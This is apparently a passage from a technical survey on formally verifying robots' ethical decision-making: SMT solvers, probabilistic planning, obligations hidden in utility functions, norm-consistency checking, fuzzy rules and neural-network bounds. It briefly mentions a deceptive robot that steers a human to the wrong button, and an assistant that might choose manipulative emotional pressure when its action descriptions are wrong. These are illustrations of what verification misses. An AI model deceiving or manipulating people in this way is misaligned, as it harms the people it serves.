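A satisfiability solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make a formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts statements about numbers, such as h < 1.5. Z3, which Priya and Rao applied to loan decisions, is an SMT solver. To verify a property, an engineer writes a formula that describes a counterexample and asks the solver for values that fit. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds for every possible value, even if there are infinitely many.

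Suppose a robot scores each action by adding three times the human's distance from danger to its own distance from danger, and picks the action with the higher score. Both distances lie between 0 and 3 metres. The engineer wants to prove that the robot never picks an action that leaves the human nearer danger than the alternative would. With h for the human's distance and r for the robot's, a counterexample consists of two actions for which

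3h₁ + r₁ > 3h₂ + r₂ and h₁ < h₂.

A solver would quickly return values such as these:

| Action | Human from danger | Robot from danger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 5.0 |
| B | 1.5 m | 0 m | 4.5 |

The robot picks A, which keeps it 2 metres from danger but leaves the human half a metre nearer danger than B would.

The solver finds such values in two stages. It first treats each inequality as either true or false and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the formula's logical structure. A second procedure then tests whether any numbers fit that combination. If none do, the procedure identifies a few inequalities that contradict each other. The solver records the contradiction and tries another combination.

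The engineer might settle for a weaker property, that the robot never picks an action that leaves the human a metre or more nearer danger. The second condition then becomes h₂ − h₁ ≥ 1. The first condition is equivalent to r₁ − r₂ > 3(h₂ − h₁), so r₁ − r₂ must exceed 3. But the robot's distances both lie between 0 and 3, so their difference is at most 3. No values satisfy both conditions, so the property holds for all distances. An explicit search in steps of 1 cm would have to check 301⁴ combinations, about 8.2 billion, and would still miss the distances in between.

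A solver could also check the functions that apply the 1.5-metre threshold, the part of the NAO robots' module that AJPF left out. The engineer would ask the solver for two distances at which the function ranks higher the action that leaves the human nearer danger. If the function had its signs reversed, like the printed definition, 0.5 and 2 metres would be such a pair. For the correct function, no such pair exists at any threshold, and the solver can prove this because the threshold can be a variable too.

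A weight is harder to leave open because w × h multiplies two unknowns. Solvers handle sums of unknowns well but often handle products poorly. An algorithm can always give an answer for real numbers, but it can take extremely long, and no algorithm can settle every case for whole numbers. Even with sums alone, a solver's running time on a particular formula is hard to predict. A proof about exact real numbers also doesn't cover a program's rounding errors. Solvers can model 64-bit arithmetic precisely, but this is usually much slower.

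Everything above concerns a single decision. For a module that runs indefinitely, a solver can use induction. It looks for an initial state that violates the property, and then for a step from a state that satisfies the property to one that violates it. If neither exists, no run of any length contains a violation. This works even for the module that counts its decisions, which an exhaustive search cannot handle, and letting the count be any whole number does not make the proof take longer.

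Induction often fails on the first attempt because the solver finds a bad step from a state that the program can never reach. Someone then has to strengthen the property to exclude that state, although tools can sometimes do this automatically.

### Numbers on a finite graph

Probabilities and rewards cause less trouble than distances, because they can be labels on a finite graph. Suppose a person is standing beside a hole. Every second she falls in with probability 0.1, walks away for good with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where she is. If p is the probability that she eventually falls in, then

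p = 0.1 + 0.6p,

which gives p = 0.25. Replacing 0.1 with 0.137 would change the answer without adding any states. A probabilistic model checker sets up an equation like this for each state and solves them all together, which is how PRISM obtained the figure of 0.71875 for the consequence engine's grid.

If the robot can choose between actions, the graph becomes a Markov decision process. It has finitely many states and actions, a probability for each possible result of an action, and a reward for each step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) use the rewards only for the robot's task and express its ethics as a separate constraint. They argue that using a single reward for both would mean putting the task and the ethics on one scale when they have no common measure, and that small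 changes to the reward can cause large changes in behaviour.

Their method finds the highest-reward policy that satisfies the constraint. It considers whole sequences of actions, whereas they describe ethical governors such as the e-puck's as "myopic". Such a planner could have avoided the first move on the consequence engine's grid that put human 2 out of the robot's reach.

The calculation uses the quantity μ(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these quantities, so a standard linear-programming method can find the best policy. The simplest ethical constraint, which Svegliato and his co-authors base on divine command theory, forbids certain states:

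T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f.

Here T(s, a, f) is the probability that action a leads from state s to forbidden state f. The product is zero only if a never leads from s to f or the policy never takes a in s. With 1,000 states, five actions and ten forbidden states, checking a policy against this constraint takes at most 100,000 operations.

If every available action has even a 1% chance of letting someone fall, no policy satisfies a constraint that strictly bans that risk, and Svegliato and colleagues call the system "unrealizable". Another of their constraints assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and limits the expected total penalty. This permits small risks, but someone has to choose the penalties and the limit.

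In simulations of a self-driving car, the method produced policies that met the moral requirements. In a user study, experts in planning and robotics made fewer mistakes and worked faster with the method than when altering the decision model directly. The guarantee depends on the probabilities in the model, and an engineer must divide the robot's surroundings into finitely many states before the method can start.

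### Obligations hidden in a utility function

Many systems already combine all their considerations in a single utility function. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose utility function permits it to put other people at risk to protect its passengers. Other drivers would want to know this, but even the designers might not notice it in the numbers.

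A year earlier, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, had shown how to calculate which obligations such numbers imply. They count something as an obligation if every optimal action guarantees it, whatever other agents do. Their program takes a finite graph with a weight on each transition and works as follows:

1. For each available action, calculate the highest and lowest total value of any run that begins with it.
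2. Discard an action if its highest value is lower than another action's lowest. The remaining actions are optimal.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that begins with an optimal action has the required property.

Suppose a car is joining a motorway. If it yields, the total value is between 6 and 8, and if it pushes in, between 1 and 5. Only yielding is optimal, so if yielding always prevents a collision on the next step, the car is obliged to avoid one. If a designer increases the reward for fast merging, the value of pushing in might be between 1 and 7. Its highest value is no longer below 6, the lowest value of yielding, so both actions are optimal and the car is no longer obliged to avoid a collision.

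The same thing happened in their case study, which used a published design for a motorway controller. In the first version of the model, another car could cause a collision almost anywhere. The car couldn't guarantee that it would avoid one, so it had no obligation to do so. In the second version, a collision happened only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. With a large weight on yielding, the car was obliged to avoid a collision on the next step. With different weights on the same graph, this obligation disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively.

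When the weights made polite cruising the only optimal action, the car also lost its permission to leave the motorway early, which an ambulance might need.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph but exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually acceptable because the formulas are short. A more serious limitation is that comparing ranges ignores how likely each outcome is. The miners' puzzle, a standard example in the logic of duties, illustrates the problem. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, with equal probability, and a flood is coming. Rescuers can block either shaft or leave both open.

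| Action | Saved if miners are in shaft 1 | Saved if miners are in shaft 2 | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave both open | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people would leave both shafts open. But no action's best result is worse than another's worst, so comparing ranges makes all three actions optimal and doesn't oblige the rescuers to leave both open. Comparing expected values does oblige them to. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) applies a logic based on expected value to this puzzle and proves that its rules of inference are sound and complete, meaning they derive all the formulas that are true in every model and no others.

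The 2022 method also uses expected value, because it is designed for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In one example, an action leads to a value of 10 or 5 with equal probability, so its expected value is 7.5. The best alternative is worth 7. Both results of the first action make a fact B true, so the agent is obliged to bring about B. If the 10 were an 8, the first action would be worth 6.5 and the obligation would disappear.

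Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that a system may have thousands of obligations, most of them trivial, such as the obligation to start in its starting state. They therefore added a program that learns from a designer's feedback which obligations are interesting and searches for more of them. So far they have tested it only in a pilot study.

An "obligation" in this sense is whichever action scores highest. Vanderelst and Winfield's deceptive robot, which puts a minus sign in front of the human's value, would therefore have an obligation to send her to the wrong button. Discovering this obligation would be very useful, but a person would still have to recognise that it is wrong. The 2022 logic also rules out conflicting obligations by definition, so it cannot represent a dilemma.

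### Social and ethical rules with numeric measures

SLEEC rules often contain deadlines and measurements. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) treats every measurement as a number and sets no upper limit on numbers or times. This leaves infinitely many cases, so the paper uses a solver to test whether a set of rules is consistent.

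One of their rules requires a care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. The tool translates it into a logical formula: for every request at a time t when the user is not underdressed, the robot opens the curtains at some time between t and t + 30.

Rules that seem reasonable separately can still conflict. Suppose one event requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes, and ten minutes later another event forbids it from opening them for the next 30 minutes. If the curtains are still closed when the ban starts, the ban covers all the remaining time and the robot must break one of the rules. The conflict would not arise if the robot had opened the curtains at once, so a few test runs could easily miss it.

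Feng and colleagues found 62 problems in 233 rules for nine systems, including drones that detect tree diseases and care robots. Their tool checks for conflicts, redundant rules, rules that prevent the system from doing its job, and harmful behaviour that the rules allow. A solver's proof would mean little to a lawyer or a nurse, so the tool traces it back to the original rules and highlights the clauses responsible.

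The people who wrote the rules, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, worked separately from the people who built the tool. But they were also co-authors of the paper, so the case studies are weak evidence that outsiders could use the tool. Every conflict the tool reports is genuine, but it misses some that arise only in particular situations.

A robot's design can break its rules even when the rules are consistent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to check a design against the rules, including their deadlines. Its example is ALMI, a robot that helps elderly and disabled people at home. In one candidate design, the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The checker returns a run in which the user falls to the floor while the robot is fetching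 ingredients for a meal. Three units of time pass before the robot abandons the task, and two more before it calls for help.

This is one of the most recent results about a robot's ethical rules. A successful check would guarantee that the design responds in time to a fall, but not that the robot notices the fall. Existing tools can translate the design into code.

### Degrees of risk

Some conditions in such rules are matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that opens the curtains on request, refuses if the user is undressed, but opens them anyway if the user is "highly distressed". With any fixed threshold for distress, a tiny difference in distress could change what the robot does. Fuzzy logic avoids this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

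In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) apply their fuzzy approach to a care robot whose patient refuses to take her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again immediately. It rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and converts each rating into degrees of truth for three labels, such as "low", "medium" and "high". Nine rules, one for each pair of labels, determine the risk, and three more choose an action based on the risk.

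Each rule has a certainty factor. The program multiplies this factor by the lowest degree of truth among the rule's conditions to get the degree of truth of the rule's conclusion.

The rules form a fuzzy Petri net, a graph with a node for each statement and one for each rule. Dyoub and Lisi searched it for missing rules, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none. The degrees of truth didn't enlarge this search because the search covered only the connections between the rules.

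A comparison with a reference model that represents the judgement of medical experts then showed that the robot's model lacked one relevant factor, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. This factor was added and two cases were tested, each of which had to produce a result above 0.7.

- In the first case, "high severity" had a degree of 0.9 and "bad mental condition" 0.8. The degree of "high risk" was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the model passed.
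- In the second case, "medium severity" had a degree of 0.9, while "good mental condition" and "medium long-term consequences" both had 0.8. The degree of "low risk" was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi report the same figure for "try again later", so the model failed.

The second calculation seems to leave out a step, because the rule that chooses the action has its own certainty factor of 0.8. Including it gives 0.512. The model then can't meet the requirement however certain the inputs are, because even if every condition had a degree of 1, the result would be 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Either the certainty factors or the requirement must change. A solver could show that no inputs pass, whereas each test covers only one set of inputs.

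A doctor can easily read and criticise the rules, but is less likely to foresee how the certainty factors combine over two steps. Dyoub and Lisi have so far implemented only the part of the system that assesses risk.

### Proofs by deduction

None of these methods covers a robot's continuous movement between decisions. For that, engineers can use a theorem prover, a program that checks or constructs a proof step by step.

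Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still. Its speed is v and it can slow down at a rate b, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If it starts braking while its distance d from her is greater than v²/(2b), it never reaches her. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance also shrinks at the rate v, because v falls at the rate b. The difference between the two was positive when braking began and stays constant, so d never reaches 0.

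This short argument covers every speed, braking rate and distance. At 1 metre per second, with a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 25 cm to stop. If it decides only every half-second, it may travel another 50 cm before it starts to brake, so it needs 75 cm in total.

Theorem provers such as KeYmaera X handle systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. They are less automatic than model checkers because someone usually has to find the quantity that stays constant or otherwise guide the proof. Proofs also become harder if the robot can turn or the person can walk. If the person can walk into the robot, braking can't prevent contact, and an engineer can prove at most that the robot has stopped by the time they touch.

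Deduction can also address ethical questions without any scores. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns Kant's principle of universal law into a formal logic. In the main example, Karli needs money to travel and wants to borrow it from Jan with a promise to repay that she does not intend to keep. If everyone who needed money for travel made a false promise to somebody, nobody would believe such promises, and they would no longer bring in money. Karli's plan is forbidden under the logic because it would then defeat its own purpose.

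The proof applies to any number of people, but the logic can't derive the conclusion unless someone supplies the fact that nobody would believe the promises. Olson demonstrates the method on three cases from Kantian ethics. Because the logic makes general statements about all agents and actions, no program can settle every question in it, so a theorem prover might search forever for a proof that doesn't exist.

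### Bounding a neural network's output

A neural network is also a formula, though its numbers come from training and there may be millions of them. In a common type, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with 0. A verifier calculates limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs.

Consider a tiny network that estimates danger from a single number x, which ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how close a person is to a hazard:

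n₁ = max(0, x)
n₂ = max(0, x − 1)
danger = n₁ − n₂

We want to prove that the danger score never exceeds 1. The first neuron's output, n₁, lies between 0 and 2, and the second's, n₂, lies between 0 and 1, so the danger score must lie between −1 and 2. These limits are correct but too wide to prove this, because the upper limit combines the highest value of n₁ with the lowest value of n₂, which never occur together.

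The verifier can split the range at x = 1. Below 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the danger score equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1, the score is x − (x − 1) = 1. The property therefore holds for every x between 0 and 2.

Splitting works like abstraction refinement, where a false alarm leads to a more detailed model. Each neuron has two cases, depending on whether its sum is positive, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers are designed to find limits that are tight enough without many splits, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

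The property is also difficult to state. An engineer can specify a range of distances, but nobody can write a formula that describes every picture of a person lying on the floor. A common substitute is to prove that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover a picture taken from another angle, and the network's answer to the original picture may be wrong.

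Farrell and colleagues report on an underwater robot whose engineers combined this kind of verification with other methods. The robot follows a pipe or cable along the seabed while avoiding obstacles. It has no GPS, its sonar gives limited information, and currents push it off course. A neural network divides the sonar image into regions and labels them. The engineers verified the networks for this task and some aspects of the closed loop, in which the network's output affects how the robot moves and the movement affects the next image. To allow for uncertainty about the surroundings, they added runtime calculations of the states the robot could reach.

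These results support claims about how the robot perceives and moves under stated assumptions, but the robot makes no ethical decisions. For an ethical decision module, similar results could show that an input such as "there is a person ahead" is reliable within certain limits, but not that the module responds to it correctly. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between explicit rules and learned components as a compromise, since the rules are often easier to understand and verify, while the learned components usually cope better with large problems.

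### Checking what a learned planner proposes

An engineer can also leave the learned component unverified and check its proposals with a small set of rules. Drechsler and Plump's C program can work this way. An agent or planner, which could be a language model, proposes several actions. Another component describes each action by answering yes-or-no questions, and the program ranks the actions by the answers.

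The printed version has six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action involves a deliberate lie or endangers someone's life. An action therefore has 2⁶ = 64 possible descriptions, which form 4,096 pairs. A computer could test every pair in well under a second and prove, for example, that the program never prefers an action that breaks a strict rule to one that doesn't. The planner's size doesn't affect this test, because the program receives only the six answers.

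Drechsler and Plump stress that the guarantee depends on those answers. Their example is an assistant that can persuade a user through misleading emotional pressure or by presenting the facts and leaving the decision to her. If the description of the first option records a violation of her autonomy, the program chooses the second. But the program can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, so if the description is wrong, it may apply its rules correctly and still choose manipulation. Their table of ethical properties includes non-manipulation, but the printed code has no question about it, so the choice in this example depends entirely on the answer about autonomy.

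Even a low error rate in describing actions may be too high for a robot. If a robot made one decision a second, as the NAO robots did, and 1% of its descriptions were wrong, it would act on about 36 wrong descriptions an hour. If the same language model both proposed and described the actions, a misunderstanding that led it to propose a bad action could also lead it to describe that action wrongly.

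Some researchers build the rules into the learning process instead. Scheutz and Little have an agent watch expert demonstrations to learn which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. The agent must then take the obligatory actions, which leaves it less to learn by trial and error. A checker could verify that the agent meets these obligations, but the agent might have mistaken an expert's bad habit for an obligation.

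In a doctoral dissertation, Neufeld argues that most attempts to build ethical agents by reinforcement learning ignore the complexities of reasoning about norms, and that temporal logic can express such norms only to a limited extent. One difficulty is specifying what an agent should do after it breaks a rule. If an engineer writes "never bump into anyone" as □ ¬bump, a single bump makes the formula false for the whole run, whatever the robot does next, so the formula gives no basis for stopping to call for help. A rule layer that ranks the available actions can still rank calling for help above driving on, if it has a rule about helping injured people and the planner proposes the call.
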